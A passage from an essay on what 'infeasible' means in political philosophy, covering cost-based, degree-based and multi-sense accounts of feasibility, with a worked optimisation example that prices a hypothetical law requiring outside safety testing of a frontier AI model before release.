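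These laws show that institutions can work with terms whose meaning includes cost. They are weaker evidence that cost is part of feasibility in general. Asquith contrasted "reasonably practicable" with what is possible, and the Supreme Court began from a definition that a defender of the inability view could accept. Under each law, an institution also has the authority to decide how much cost is too much. If a court finds that a precaution is not reasonably practicable, the mine owner has met the legal duty. Someone who thinks the law requires too little of mine owners can accept the court's finding and still campaign to change the law.

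### The objective-or-subjective dilemma

Southwood and Goodin do not deny that people use "infeasible" to mean "too costly", but they argue that such a claim cannot end an argument. If the claim is objective, it relies on disputed values, and if it is subjective, it does not settle what ought to be done.

Suppose first that a policy's costs must really be unacceptable for it to be infeasible. Southwood and Goodin imagine a wealthy state that opens its borders, after which tens of thousands of migrants arrive every day, take all the unskilled jobs and set off growing unrest. A critic says this would be intolerable and that open borders are therefore infeasible. But anyone who thinks the state ought to open its borders regardless must already deny that these costs are unacceptable. The critic and the supporter are still arguing about values, though they now frame it as an argument about the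 word "infeasible".

This can happen even when both sides appeal to the same value. In 2016 the German politician Horst Seehofer defended controls at Europe's external borders by saying that free movement inside the Schengen area depended on them. Southwood and Goodin point out that his argument doesn't settle whose free movement matters more, the Europeans' or the Syrians'.

A critic might reply that nearly everyone in a liberal democracy values prosperity and social cohesion, and that this agreement settles the matter in practice. Southwood and Goodin answer that people who agree that cohesion matters may still disagree about whether it matters more than what migrants would gain. They add that even if most people agreed about that too, they could be wrong. Closed borders are convenient for people who already live in rich countries, who may therefore give too much weight to the values that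 favour keeping them closed.

Suppose instead that a policy is infeasible if the community regards its costs as unacceptable. This version does well on neutrality, because a nationalist and a cosmopolitan could commission a survey and agree on what it showed. But they couldn't infer from the result what their country ought to do. Southwood and Goodin imagine a virulently racist society in which people regard any immigration as too costly because it would spoil the nation's racial purity. It plainly doesn't follow that this society has no obligation to let anyone in, since people may be unwilling to bear costs that they ought to bear.

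The same problem arises if the limit comes from the agent's own convictions, as in Southwood's description of the subjective account. Racist convictions no more excuse a government than they would excuse a racist public.

### Why "not without losing B" does not refute A

In the ship case, a claim of infeasibility can also be defended without defining feasibility in terms of cost. Perhaps "feasible" does refer to ability, as the inability view holds, but the view's defenders misunderstand what "saving the ship" means. When we ask whether the captain can save the ship, we may be asking whether he can save it *without killing the passengers*. On this reading, he is unable to save it, however hard he tries or whatever reward he is offered.

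Claims about policy often have this form. The economist Milton Friedman said it was obvious that "you can't have free immigration and a welfare state". He meant that free immigration is out of the question because it would mean losing the welfare state. A single-minded supporter of open borders might reply that we should get rid of the welfare state, but Southwood and Goodin note that Friedman was not offering this as an option.

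Southwood and Goodin grant, for the sake of argument, that no state can both open its borders and keep its welfare state. If "ought" implies "can", it follows that no state ought to do both, but not that no state ought to open its borders. By the same reasoning, if an agent cannot bring about A without losing B, the agent has no obligation to bring about A while keeping B. This doesn't rule out the proposal to bring about A and accept the loss of B.

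The critic could insist that "open borders" means open borders with the welfare state intact, just as "saving the ship" seemed to mean saving it without killing anyone. Southwood and Goodin find this implausible, because someone who wants open borders even if it means losing the welfare state surely supports open borders.

They also think the ship case helps the critic of open borders less than it seems to. Most people would say that the captain *ought not* to save the ship. That answer makes sense only if "save the ship" refers to the way he can actually save it, which is to drown the passengers. If it meant saving the ship without killing anyone, the answer would be strange, because that would be an excellent thing to do. So even in this case, "ought" is not restricted to ways of saving the ship that kill no one, and the critic cannot simply assume that it carries a similar restriction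 elsewhere.

To get from "A is impossible without losing B" to "nobody ought to bring about A", the critic must also assume that A is worth pursuing only if we can keep B. This premise is easy to accept in the captain's case, because hardly anyone thinks a ship is worth its passengers' lives. In Friedman's case it is contested, because people disagree about whether the freedom to migrate matters more than the welfare state. The premise, which connects two outcomes, is easy to miss because it resembles "ought implies can", a principle about a single outcome.

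A claim of infeasibility may also apply only to certain means. If a constitution forbids a government to open the borders, for example, the government cannot open them constitutionally. Southwood and Goodin reply that the government may be able to amend the constitution first, which would make opening the borders feasible. They cite the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who held that someone who has sworn to do something that is impossible only for now must do all he can to make it possible.

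Guillery makes a similar point about anarchism. Critics who call a stateless society infeasible usually mean that nobody could bring one about while preserving personal security or a fair distribution of wealth, and rarely that nobody could bring one about at all. He recommends working out what a proposal would need alongside it to be desirable overall, describing those things in non-moral terms, and then asking whether the whole package is feasible. For open borders, the package might include a certain level of unemployment benefit. People who disagree about the value of the benefit could still investigate whether a state with open borders could afford to pay it.

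### What a defender can answer

One answer is that moral costs sometimes do make a policy impossible, because people react to them. If the captain's crew would refuse to throw anyone overboard and he could not do it alone, he cannot save the ship, even on the inability view. Guillery, drawing on Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, distinguishes actual moral costs from *believed* ones, and allows that believed costs can limit what is feasible when a policy needs the cooperation of people who hold those beliefs. *Do Normative Facts Matter... to What is Feasible* (2020) goes further, arguing that an option's moral properties can themselves crucially affect whether it is feasible. For example, people might be more willing to obey a law because it is just.

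This is a good reason to study moral costs when estimating what a government can do. But using it requires evidence about how people would react, and it gives the wrong result when a monstrous policy has willing helpers. A captain with an obedient crew could save his ship. If we still want to say that he can't, we need an explanation other than the crew's reaction.

Defenders of this view also have to explain what "achievable" without undue costs means. Southwood points out that if it means *feasible* to achieve without undue costs, the definition is circular. The obvious fix is to borrow a test from a rival account, for example by adding a limit on costs to the conditional test. This avoids the circularity but turns the cost-based account into a version of its rival.

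The view faces a harder problem when every option is terrible. Southwood objects that we should not always set aside an option with undue costs, as we would an infeasible one, because the alternatives may be even worse. Suppose a town can survive a flood only by letting the water into either its farmland or its hospital. The council would be foolish to rule out flooding the farmland just because losing it would be dreadful.

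A defender can reply that the loss of the farmland is not *undue*, since the alternative is worse. This seems right, but the council must then compare all its options before it can say which are feasible. By that point it has nearly finished deliberating, so it can no longer use judgements of infeasibility to avoid considering bad options.

The defender can escape the dilemma by denying that infeasibility has to be an argument-stopper. Southwood concedes that using "feasible" in a value-laden way would hardly be an abuse of language, and that ordinary usage cannot settle which account is right. If feasibility claims have several uses, as Carey argues, some of them may not need an argument-stopper. For example, a minister comparing three ways to cut air pollution may reasonably want to know which of them she could carry out within her budget, even if the answer would not bind people who would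 have given her a larger budget.

Some cost-based claims can end an argument, as long as everyone involved accepts the limit. The people on the ship's bridge can reject the idea of drowning the passengers without a theory of feasibility. Southwood and Goodin's doubts about agreement apply much less here than in the case of open borders, because the people who reject the idea do not gain by rejecting it. Agreement deserves less trust when the people who agree are protecting an advantage, and when those who would benefit from the policy have no say.

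A defender who takes this view can still call costly policies infeasible, but has to say what the limit is and why nobody should exceed it. *Edwards* offers a sensible rule about who should have to justify such a claim. The Coal Board knew its own mines and stood to save money by leaving a roadway unsupported, and the court required the Board to prove that the cost of the precaution would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. A company that calls a safety requirement infeasible because of its cost is in much the same position. It has the best information about the cost and an interest in a high estimate, and industry estimates have sometimes proved wrong.

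## The view that feasibility has degrees or several senses

The inability view and the cost-based account both assume a single line between feasible and infeasible, though they put it in different places. Other philosophers think that feasibility comes in degrees, that the line moves as resources grow, or that "feasible" has several meanings, each with its own line.

### Feasibility as a matter of degree

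Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, argues that yes-or-no tests of feasibility are of little use in politics. Under a strict test, we would give up on very good outcomes that we might have achieved. A lenient test avoids that mistake but counts nearly everything as feasible. She keeps a lenient test for extreme cases. An outcome O passes it if some agent has an available action A that would give O a probability above zero, written P(O | A) > 0.

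For everything else she proposes a scale:

feasibility of O = P(O | best available action)

The best action here is the one that makes O most likely. To judge how feasible it is to break a window, we should consider throwing a brick at it and ignore the option of staring at it.

Suppose a town council wants fewer people to fall ill after swimming in the river. It could improve its sewage treatment or try to get upstream farms to keep manure out of the water. The figures below are invented.

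| | Sewage treatment | Farm agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with a weak attempt | 40% (repair the old plant) | 5% (send leaflets) |
| Chance of success with the best attempt | 90% (build a new plant) | 30% (pay the farmers) |
| Illnesses prevented each year if it works | 20 | 100 |
| Average result of the best attempt | 18 | 30 |

Better sewage treatment, at 90 per cent, is three times as feasible as the farm agreement, at 30 per cent. If the two attempts cost the same and a failed attempt prevents no illness, the council still does better on average by paying the farmers. Low feasibility counts against a policy, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Lawford-Smith thinks only a score of zero rules a policy out.

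On Lawford-Smith's account, cost and effort do not make an action less feasible. She imagines a man who could try to save his marriage by staging his wife's favourite opera. This would take all his time and money, but he has both, so he can do it. Betting your savings on black at a casino takes no effort, but it is a less feasible way to double them than many others because you will lose slightly more than half the time. Being "too costly" is therefore a reason against a policy, but never a kind of infeasibility.

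The agent's own reluctance does not lower the feasibility score either, although other people's does. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, but his reluctance to do so makes it much less feasible for Australia to take them in.

An estimate of feasibility can still contain an assumption about cost. Lawford-Smith's definition uses the attempt most likely to work, whatever it costs. If the council could raise its chances with the farmers to 60 per cent by paying them three times as much, the feasibility of the agreement is 60 per cent. A councillor who puts it at 30 per cent has assumed a limit on what the council will pay. A low estimate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attempt it describes.

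### What present resources can reach

In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, Wiens prefers a yes-or-no notion of feasibility, but the boundary between feasible and infeasible can move. He starts from the economist's production frontier and adds to its list of inputs. Besides money and labour, a reform may need technology, working institutions, and people who can be motivated to carry it out. Wiens treats each of these as a limited stock.

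A society can convert some of one resource into another, for example by using its institutions to make people more willing to cooperate. It can also use resources now to have more later, perhaps by using political will to pass a reform that makes later cooperation easier. An outcome is feasible only if the society could build up enough resources in these ways to achieve it.

The stock of resources has to meet all the requirements at once. Wiens imagines an outcome that needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million, using units only for illustration. Suppose a government has exactly enough institutional capacity and technology, 16 units of motivation and $17 million, and that every $1 million it spends on persuasion produces one more unit of motivation. It could get enough motivation by spending $4 million, but then it would have only $13 million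 left. The government can't achieve the outcome this year, but the outcome may be feasible next year if the government can save another $2 million by then.

When Wiens calls infeasible outcomes "too expensive", he means that no stock of resources we could attain would be enough to achieve them. This differs from the cost-based account, despite the similar wording. His frontier has no moral content, so an outcome can lie within it even if the sacrifices needed to reach it would be wrong. If a country could become more equal only under an authoritarian government, greater equality might be feasible but undesirable. Similarly, a policy that would use up money needed for hospitals may be well within the frontier, and the objection to it is that the hospitals matter more.

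One of Wiens's examples shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of expense. Prodipto Ghosh, a former Indian civil servant, said in 2012 that it was not feasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases, because doing so with the technology of the time would severely constrain growth. Wiens cites the remark as a case where reluctance to give up growth limits what is feasible. But Ghosh's reason is a cost, since India could have cut more and grown more slowly. Wiens counts motivation as a limit only where people are incapable of choosing an option, and the remark does not show that India's leaders were incapable of choosing slower growth.

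If a policy is beyond the frontier for a given date, it can't be achieved by then. But Wiens doubts that anyone can estimate the frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term, because nobody can say precisely what a distant outcome would require or what it would take to build up the resources. This is a reason to distrust confident claims of feasibility as well as infeasibility. He also presents his condition as necessary but not sufficient, so a policy within the frontier might still be infeasible for some other reason.

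### Many readings of one word

Suppose someone says it is not feasible to introduce participatory democracy, in which citizens themselves take part in making decisions. In *The Concept of Feasibility*, Guillery thinks a sensible reply would be "holding fixed what?" The statement is probably true if we hold fixed the present parties, voting system and public opinion, but probably false if we hold fixed only the laws of physics. Between these, we might let opinion and institutions change but hold fixed some deep facts about human nature. Guillery sets aside the reading that fixes only the laws of physics, because he thinks it matches neither ordinary speech nor any practical decision. But he argues that many narrower readings are legitimate, and that none is obviously the one that limits what morality can require of us.

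Which reading of feasibility matters depends on the decision, so the same system can be infeasible for one decision and feasible for another. Guillery imagines a small party with a few seats in parliament. If the party is deciding whether to build a coalition to vote for participatory democracy, the present parties and voters' preferences may be enough to show that the effort would be wasted. But if it is deciding whether to campaign to change people's minds, it makes little sense to treat their present opinions as fixed.

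Whatever we hold fixed, Guillery counts an outcome as feasible only if the agent can bring it about "competently", so that success owes enough to the agent's skill, and "safely", so that the attempt would not easily have failed. He describes a good darts player with a brick wall between her and the board. A landslide might happen to move a rock to where she could stand on it and throw over the wall. Her throw would then be skilful, but hitting the bullseye isn't feasible for her, because it depends on the landslide.

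Guillery argues that feasibility has several senses because any single definition gives the wrong answer in some cases. Wiens, for example, has to specify how many times we may convert one resource into another. If Wiens allows only one conversion, his account excludes reforms that need two easy steps, such as winning over the public and then raising the money. If he sets no limit, almost anything counts as feasible, including proportional representation in the United Kingdom, which people can reasonably call infeasible in at least one sense. A deadline would help by limiting how many conversions are possible, but someone would still have to choose the deadline. Guillery says that such problems make only a preliminary case for several senses, since someone may find a better single definition.

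On the many-senses view, a cost assumption can be one of the facts a speaker holds fixed. "We can't build the railway" may be true if we hold tax rates where they are and false if we let them rise. So calling something infeasible cannot settle an argument until both sides know which facts are fixed and agree that they should be. Guillery gives no general rule for choosing these facts, so people can pick whichever ones produce the answer they want. His example of the small party suggests, as a rough guide, that we should not hold a fact fixed if the action under discussion is an attempt to change it.

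### Hamlin's four aspects

Hamlin also divides feasibility up, but he thinks the parts belong to one complex concept. Hamlin distinguishes four aspects:

- **Resource feasibility** concerns what materials and technology allow.
- **Value feasibility** concerns which values we can realise together, and what we can do while respecting them.
- **Human feasibility** concerns what people are physically able to do and what can motivate them.
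- **Institutional feasibility** concerns which institutions could work, given the people who would run them and live under them.

Each aspect has an *absolute* and a *relative* form. Absolute feasibility assumes near-ideal conditions, such as complete knowledge, while relative feasibility takes our current knowledge, people and institutions as given.

This scheme separates moral constraints from resource constraints. A farm might produce more meat by treating animals as mere resources. If we insist on treating them properly, the higher output is resource feasible but not value feasible. A critic who uses Hamlin's terms has to say which kind of feasibility she is denying. People who care less about animals can then see that they disagree with her about values.

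Hamlin uses the relative form of institutional feasibility to explain the phrase "politically infeasible". In a democracy, parties win votes by committing themselves to policies, and voters punish them for breaking their word. This usually works well, but sometimes parties commit themselves to positions that leave no room for compromise. A solution may then exist that nobody can reach within the current political system. The obstacle is real, and Hamlin does not reduce it to laziness or bad faith, but it is relative to those commitments and institutions, both of which can change.

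How strongly a judgment of infeasibility counts against a policy therefore depends on the type of infeasibility. If a policy needs more of some element than exists in the world, no argument about its benefits can make it feasible. If it is infeasible only given present knowledge or institutions, that may be a reason for research or reform. A judgment of value infeasibility can rule out a policy only for people who accept the value and agree that it should come first.

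### Whether "feasible" means "likely"

On the *simple probability account*, an action is feasible for an agent if and only if the agent is sufficiently likely to do it. Southwood attributes this account to Joseph Carens's *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013), and to Jurgen De Wispelaere and Jose Antonio Noguera, who write about basic income. Unlike Lawford-Smith's scale, it does not assume that the agent tries. It would explain why Carens can believe that justice requires open borders and also call them far from feasible, since no wealthy state is likely to open its borders soon.

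On this account, there is no difference between impossible and too costly. A government might fail to build a sea wall because no engineer knows how to build one there, or because ministers would rather cut taxes. The wall is equally infeasible in both cases if it is equally unlikely to be built.

The main objection is again that unwillingness would excuse people from their duties. If people have a duty to do something only when it is feasible, and it is feasible only when they are likely to do it, then a factory owner who will almost certainly keep dumping solvent in a lake has no duty to stop. That is plainly wrong, because people can have a duty to do what they are unlikely to do.

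To avoid this conclusion, we have to give up one of the two premises. Most critics reject the second, and with it the account. A defender can keep the account by denying that "ought" implies "feasible", as many philosophers do for other reasons. But then calling a policy infeasible no longer shows that the agent has no duty to carry it out. Either way, a low probability cannot settle what the agent ought to do.

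It can still matter a lot to everyone else. Lawford-Smith points out that we would be foolish to rely on someone to act if we have no influence over him and no reason to expect him to do it. The villagers by the lake may be right to buy water filters, even though the owner could and should stop dumping tomorrow.

### Feasibility as being worth deliberating about

Southwood has recently proposed that calling something feasible marks it as worth deliberating about. The proposal is partly an alternative to the idea that feasibility limits our duties. Southwood observes that if we cannot eliminate poverty, it would be odd to decide to eliminate it, and just as odd to decide *not* to. The principle that "ought" implies "feasible" does not explain this. It implies only that we have no duty to do what is infeasible, and we often deliberate sensibly about things we have no duty to do, such as giving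 all our money to Oxfam.

He therefore distinguishes reasons for or against an action from considerations that determine whether there is anything to decide. Someone recovering from a surfing accident may ask herself whether to surf again. Her enjoyment of surfing is a reason to do so, and the danger is a reason not to. Whether she is able to surf again isn't a further reason on either side, because it determines whether she has a decision to make. He directly disagrees with Lawford-Smith, who treats feasibility as one of the things we weigh.

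Southwood thinks that when we deliberate, we aim to settle what we will do by deciding it. An action is therefore not worth deliberating about, in his sense, if an insurmountable obstacle prevents us from doing it, prevents us from deciding to do it, or prevents our decision from determining whether we succeed. A pianist who cannot bring herself to play *Chopsticks* faces the second kind of obstacle. Someone trying to hit the bullseye 100 times blindfolded faces the third, since success would be a fluke.

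High cost is not one of these. Southwood considers a communist utopia that people could create only through massive violations of human rights. Even deliberating about it might be wrong, but the mistake would be moral. Similarly, a parent should not consider abandoning a screaming toddler in a supermarket, although it would be easy to do. The same is true of the captain who could save his ship by drowning his passengers. We can refuse to discuss an option because it is appalling and still admit that people could carry it out.

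Feasibility is harder to judge for groups. A group deliberates to reach a joint decision, so Southwood thinks that if its members' disagreement is truly intractable, their joint action is not worth deliberating about and is therefore infeasible. His example is the United States and China reaching an agreement about the South China Sea. He says the same about groups that have no way of making a decision together. His account gives political conflict more weight than the dispositional account does, because feasibility does not depend on whether some enormous imaginary reward would bring the two sides together. But disagreement is intractable only if there is *no prospect* of agreement, and a long record of failed talks does not prove that. A group without a way of making decisions may also be able to create one.

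Southwood considers a suggestion to replace the word "infeasible" with "morally unacceptable", "physically impossible" or "too unlikely to be worth thinking about". He rejects it because he thinks people use the word for the same purpose even when they disagree about what it covers. He may be right about the purpose, but the disagreement still matters because a listener who hears "infeasible" may stop considering a policy over a drawback she would have accepted.

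If an action is infeasible in Southwood's sense, there is nothing left to deliberate about, so the verdict does end the argument. However, he allows that the chance of success required for feasibility may vary with the stakes. A 1 in 50 chance might be too low for a plan to shorten a bus route but high enough for a plan to stop an epidemic. Two people who agree on the probability could then disagree about whether the epidemic plan is feasible, because they disagree about how bad the epidemic would be. That would bring back the dispute about values that Southwood and Goodin wanted to keep out.

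## How to find and test a hidden cost assumption

A listener can find out whether a claim of infeasibility depends on a cost assumption without first deciding which account of feasibility is correct. It takes seven steps:

1. Complete the claim, by naming the agent, the action, the deadline, the permitted means and what the agent must not lose.
2. List every requirement, including the ones the speaker takes for granted.
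3. Find the conflict sets, the smallest groups of requirements that clash.
4. Relax each requirement in turn, and then in combination, to see whether the policy becomes possible.
5. Price each relaxation that works.
6. Say who would pay.
7. Compare the price with what the policy protects.

Step 4 shows whether the policy is outright infeasible or only cost-conditionally so.

The tools for steps 3 to 5 come from optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice within given limits. Engineers and planners use them when a computer reports that no schedule or design meets all the limits they entered.

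### The claim and its requirements

Suppose a law requires outside experts to test a new frontier model for 12,000 hours before its developer releases it, including one trial that lasts eight weeks. The developer plans to launch in six weeks and has 40 outside testers under contract, who each work 30 hours a week. Each week of delay would cost it $50 million, and additional testers would cost $300 an hour. The developer says complying is infeasible.

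By the launch date, the testers can work 40 × 30 × 6 = 7,200 hours, which is 4,800 too few. The company's full claim is therefore that it cannot complete the required testing within six weeks with the 40 testers it has. This is true, but it sounds less final than the short version because the company chose both the launch date and the number of testers.

The claim contains four requirements. In the table, *n* is the number of testers and *t* is the number of weeks until launch.

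| Requirement | In words | In symbols | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | At least 12,000 hours of testing | 30*nt* ≥ 12,000 | The legislature |
| Trial | One trial of eight weeks | *t* ≥ 8 | The legislature |
| Staff | No more than 40 testers, at 30 hours a week | *n* ≤ 40 | The company |
| Deadline | Launch within six weeks | *t* ≤ 6 | The company |

It helps to make this list detailed, because nobody will think of relaxing a requirement that isn't on it. The staff limit, for instance, combines a number of people with a 30-hour week. If the same 40 people worked 50 hours a week, they would finish the 12,000 hours in six weeks.

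A list of requirements can also be too strict. *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (Chinneck, 2007) describes studying a problem with several competing goals by turning each goal into a requirement set at its best achievable value. The conflicts between these requirements show which goals compete. A critic of a policy can create the same conflicts by accident, by asking for the earliest launch, the smallest staff and the fullest testing all at once. For each number on the list, it is worth asking what would go wrong if it were slightly different.

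### Finding the conflict sets

Chinneck's name for a conflict set is an *irreducible infeasible subset*, or IIS. In symbols, let *C* be the full list of requirements. A group *I* taken from *C* is a conflict set if it meets two conditions:

- No plan satisfies every requirement in *I*.
- For each requirement *c* in *I*, some plan satisfies all the others in *I*.

*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) states the second condition slightly differently, requiring every smaller group inside *I* to be feasible. The two versions are equivalent because a plan that satisfies a group of requirements also satisfies any part of it.

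A simple way to find a conflict set is the *deletion filter*, which *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) credits to Chinneck and Dravnieks. The user drops each requirement in turn and checks whether the rest still conflict. If they do, the dropped requirement stays out for good, and otherwise it goes back in. The requirements left after one pass form a conflict set.

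In the testing case, we might start by dropping the hours. The other three requirements still conflict, because an eight-week trial does not fit into six weeks, so we leave the hours out. If we drop the staff limit next, the trial and the deadline still conflict, so we leave the staff limit out too. If we then drop the deadline, only the trial remains, and the company can meet that, so we put the deadline back. Dropping the trial instead would leave only the deadline, which the company can also meet, so we keep the trial. The first conflict set is therefore *trial and deadline*.

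One pass finds only one conflict set, and which one depends on the order of the list. If we drop the trial first, the other three requirements still conflict, since 40 testers cannot work 12,000 hours in six weeks, so the trial stays out. Dropping any one of the remaining three lets the company meet the other two, so we put each one back. The second conflict set is *hours, staff and deadline*.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes optimisation software, warns that one problem may have many conflict sets, and that programs that search for them usually cannot guarantee finding the one with the fewest members. A conflict set is "smallest" only in the sense that removing any member would resolve its conflict.

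This matters in policy because a speaker may mention just one of several clashes. If the company mentions only a shortage of testers, a legislature might pay to train more, and then learn that the company still cannot comply. SAS's *The Linear Programming Solver*, a guide to another optimisation program, advises users to repair one conflict set, run the program again, and repeat until the program finds no more conflict sets.

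To make the policy possible, somebody has to relax at least one requirement in every conflict set. The deadline belongs to both sets, so moving it far enough would be sufficient. If the deadline stays, the legislature has to shorten the trial, and either the legislature has to cut the testing hours or the company has to add staff. Hiring alone isn't enough, because 67 testers could finish the testing hours in six weeks, but the trial would still have two weeks to run.

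### Relaxing the requirements

Dropping a requirement altogether is a crude test, since loosening it a little may be enough. To measure how much loosening a plan needs, Chinneck adds an *elastic variable*, written *e*, to each requirement:

- An upper limit, *g*(*x*) ≤ *b*, becomes *g*(*x*) − *e* ≤ *b*.
- A lower limit, *g*(*x*) ≥ *b*, becomes *g*(*x*) + *e* ≥ *b*.

Here *x* is a plan, *g*(*x*) is the amount of something the plan involves, *b* is the limit on that amount, and *e*, which can't be negative, is how far the plan may exceed the limit. The six-week deadline becomes *t* − *e* ≤ 6, so *e* = 2 allows a launch as late as eight weeks.

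The usual next step is to find the plan that minimizes the sum of the elastic variables. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) explains that wherever *e* is above zero, the plan violates the original requirement by that amount.

For a policy, a plain sum makes little sense, because it counts a week of delay as no worse than an hour of missing tests. We need to give each elastic variable a weight, *w*, equal to how bad it is to miss that limit by one unit, and minimise the total of *w* × *e*. Some weights are facts about prices, but others depend on what people value, so two people can agree on every fact and still choose different plans.

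People also disagree about what counts as the best repair. Chinneck lists several definitions, including the one that changes the fewest limits and the one with the lowest total penalty. These give different answers in the testing case:

| Plan | Testers | Weeks | Hours available | Result | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 40 | 6 | 7,200 | Too few hours; trial unfinished | None |
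| Hire only | 67 | 6 | 12,060 | Trial unfinished | Does not comply |
| Wait only | 40 | 10 | 12,000 | Complies | $200 million |
| Hire and wait | 50 | 8 | 12,000 | Complies | $100.72 million |
| Hire, with a six-week trial | 67 | 6 | 12,060 | Complies if the legislature amends the law | $1.44 million |

Waiting changes one limit, but the four-week launch delay costs $200 million. Hiring ten testers and waiting until the trial ends changes two limits and costs about half as much. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) criticises most existing methods for seeking the smallest adjustment and often overlooking what users prefer and what the plan was originally for. It mentions OptiChat, a tool that uses a language model to explain in ordinary language why a problem has no solution, then asks users for feedback.

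The amended law is by far the cheapest option, but it is a different policy. Whether it is nearly as good depends on why the legislature asked for eight weeks. If the trial is meant to catch faults that develop slowly, a six-week trial could miss the most important ones.

The table also shows that the company's claim that it cannot comply is cost-conditional. Completing an eight-week trial in six weeks is outright infeasible, but the law does not set a launch date. The company chose the six-week schedule and is keeping to it because a delay would cost $50 million a week. The cost assumption is that the company must not lose money by launching late.

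### Pricing each relaxation

The cost of the plan with 50 testers comes from two sources. Launching two weeks late costs $100 million. Ten added testers working 30 hours a week for eight weeks supply 2,400 hours, which cost $720,000 at $300 an hour. (The company pays its original 40 testers whatever it does, so their wages are not an added cost.)

To check that no other lawful plan is cheaper, let *h* be the hours that added staff supply. The existing testers supply 1,200 hours a week, so the company has to

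minimise 50,000,000(*t* − 6) + 300*h*

subject to 1,200*t* + *h* ≥ 12,000, *t* ≥ 8 and *h* ≥ 0.

Waiting one more week costs $50 million and saves at most 1,200 added hours, worth $360,000. The company should therefore launch as soon as the trial ends, after eight weeks.

We can also ask how much each requirement contributes to the cost. The *shadow price* of a limit is the change in the best achievable result when the limit moves by one unit, as a tutorial from MIT OpenCourseWare explains. The University of Texas' *Sensitivity Analysis* gives the rule for small changes, which in simplified form is

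Δ*z* = λ × Δ*b*

where Δ*b* is the change in the limit, Δ*z* is the change in the best result, and λ is the shadow price. In the testing case, the best result is the lowest cost at which the company can comply.

The shadow price of the required testing is $300 an hour, because the company would hire help for one less hour if the requirement were an hour lower. The shadow price of the trial is $49.64 million a week. If the trial were a week shorter, the company would save $50 million by launching earlier, but it would have to pay $360,000 for hired help to cover the 1,200 hours that its existing testers would no longer have time to work.

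Almost all of the cost comes from the length of the trial. Cutting the required hours from 12,000 to 9,600 would save the company only $720,000, while cutting the trial from eight weeks to seven would save nearly 70 times as much. A company that campaigns against "12,000 hours of red tape" is therefore objecting to a small part of the law's cost, and the legislature would do very little to reduce the burden by requiring fewer hours.

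Shadow prices apply only near the plan from which we calculate them. *Sensitivity Analysis 2*, a set of teaching slides, gives an example in which each extra hour of labour is worth 16.67, so 162 more hours raise the best result from 66,100 to 68,800. According to the slides, a shadow price holds only within a certain range, and it is zero for any limit that does not restrict the result. In our case, the price of an hour of testing falls to zero once the law requires fewer than 9,600 hours, because the existing staff can work that many during the trial. The price would rise if the law required so many hours that the company ran out of people to hire at $300.

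### Who pays, and what the policy protects

A total of $100.72 million leaves out who would bear the cost. The company's owners would bear most of it, as lost income from a late launch. Its customers would wait two weeks longer for the product, and some would switch to a rival. Without the law, the people a faulty model might harm would bear the risk instead.

Official spending guidance calls for this kind of breakdown. In *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, works through an invented project called Option Willow, which costs £2,959,000 in present value. The public sector pays £2,781,000, and households and organisations outside it pay the remaining £178,000.

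Separating the payers also helps show which losses are losses to society as a whole. If customers spend $30 million a week with a rival while they wait, the company loses that income but the rival gains it. A government deciding whether the law is worthwhile should not count the whole $50 million as a social cost, although it is a real cost to the company. It should also count what customers lose if they have to use a worse product or none at all.

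The last step is to compare the price with what the policy protects. The law exists because an untested model might cause a disaster, which we can suppose would do $20 billion of damage. Nobody may know how likely the disaster is, or how much testing would help. But we can still work out how much testing would *have* to help to be worth its cost:

break-even reduction in probability = cost of the policy ÷ size of the harm

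This comes to $100.72 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.005036, or about half a percentage point. If testing lowers the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, for instance, the law roughly pays for itself. With a smaller reduction, the law costs more money than it saves.

HM Treasury calls the same idea a *switching value*, the value at which an option stops being worth the money. Willow's benefits are worth £3,540,000, and its costs apart from the initial investment come to £958,000. The planned investment of £2 million could therefore rise to £2,582,000 before the costs outweighed the benefits.

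A break-even figure depends on which plan we price and what we compare it with. Someone who considers only the ten-week wait will say that testing must cut the probability by a full percentage point to break even. A six-week trial with the same number of hours would cost $1.44 million, and would break even if it cut the probability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. If the legislature could choose that trial instead, an eight-week trial would be worth the additional $99 million or so only if it lowered the probability by about half a percentage point more than the six-week trial would.

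The calculation does not show how much testing lowers the risk. That would require evidence of how often outside testers find serious faults that the developer missed, and how often the developer then fixes them. But the two sides can now dispute a specific figure, half a percentage point, instead of the vague term "infeasible".

### Asking whether the objection is the real one

People do not always reject a proposal for the reasons they give. If the company's stated reason, which we have accepted so far, is not its real one, even a careful analyst can estimate the cost of the wrong requirement.

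In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky describes people who dismiss his unusual ideas about superintelligence by saying he has no PhD. He doubts that getting one would help. He thinks most of these people reject the ideas at once because the ideas sound like science fiction, and look for a justification only when someone asks for one. If he had a PhD, he thinks, they would tell him to come back when he was a tenured professor. A person's *true rejection* is his term for whatever caused them to reject an idea, which may differ from the best reason they could offer.

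Yudkowsky's real example is Eric Drexler, who proposed building molecular-scale machines. When critics asked for technical details or told him to get a PhD, Drexler spent six years working out the details and got the PhD. Yudkowsky has never heard of those critics changing their minds. This is his impression of one case, and some of the critics may have read the details and found them unconvincing. But it is sensible to find out whether meeting an objection would make any difference before spending years on it.

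We can test an infeasibility claim by imagining that the obstacle has gone. If a company says it cannot find enough testers, we can ask whether it would support the law if the government supplied them for free. If it says no because testing would delay its launch, we can ask whether it would support the law if a public fund paid for the delay. If the answer is still no, neither staff nor money explains its opposition. It may dislike letting outsiders examine its model, or think that the testing is useless. These questions resemble the reward-or-threat test, but we use them to find out which requirement the objection depends on, not whether the company is able to try.

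Yudkowsky warns against analysing another person's motives in public, because the conversation may quickly degenerate. He suggests asking openly only about reasons that are not embarrassing, such as an intuition or the habits of a profession. People can check for less flattering reasons, such as pride, in private.

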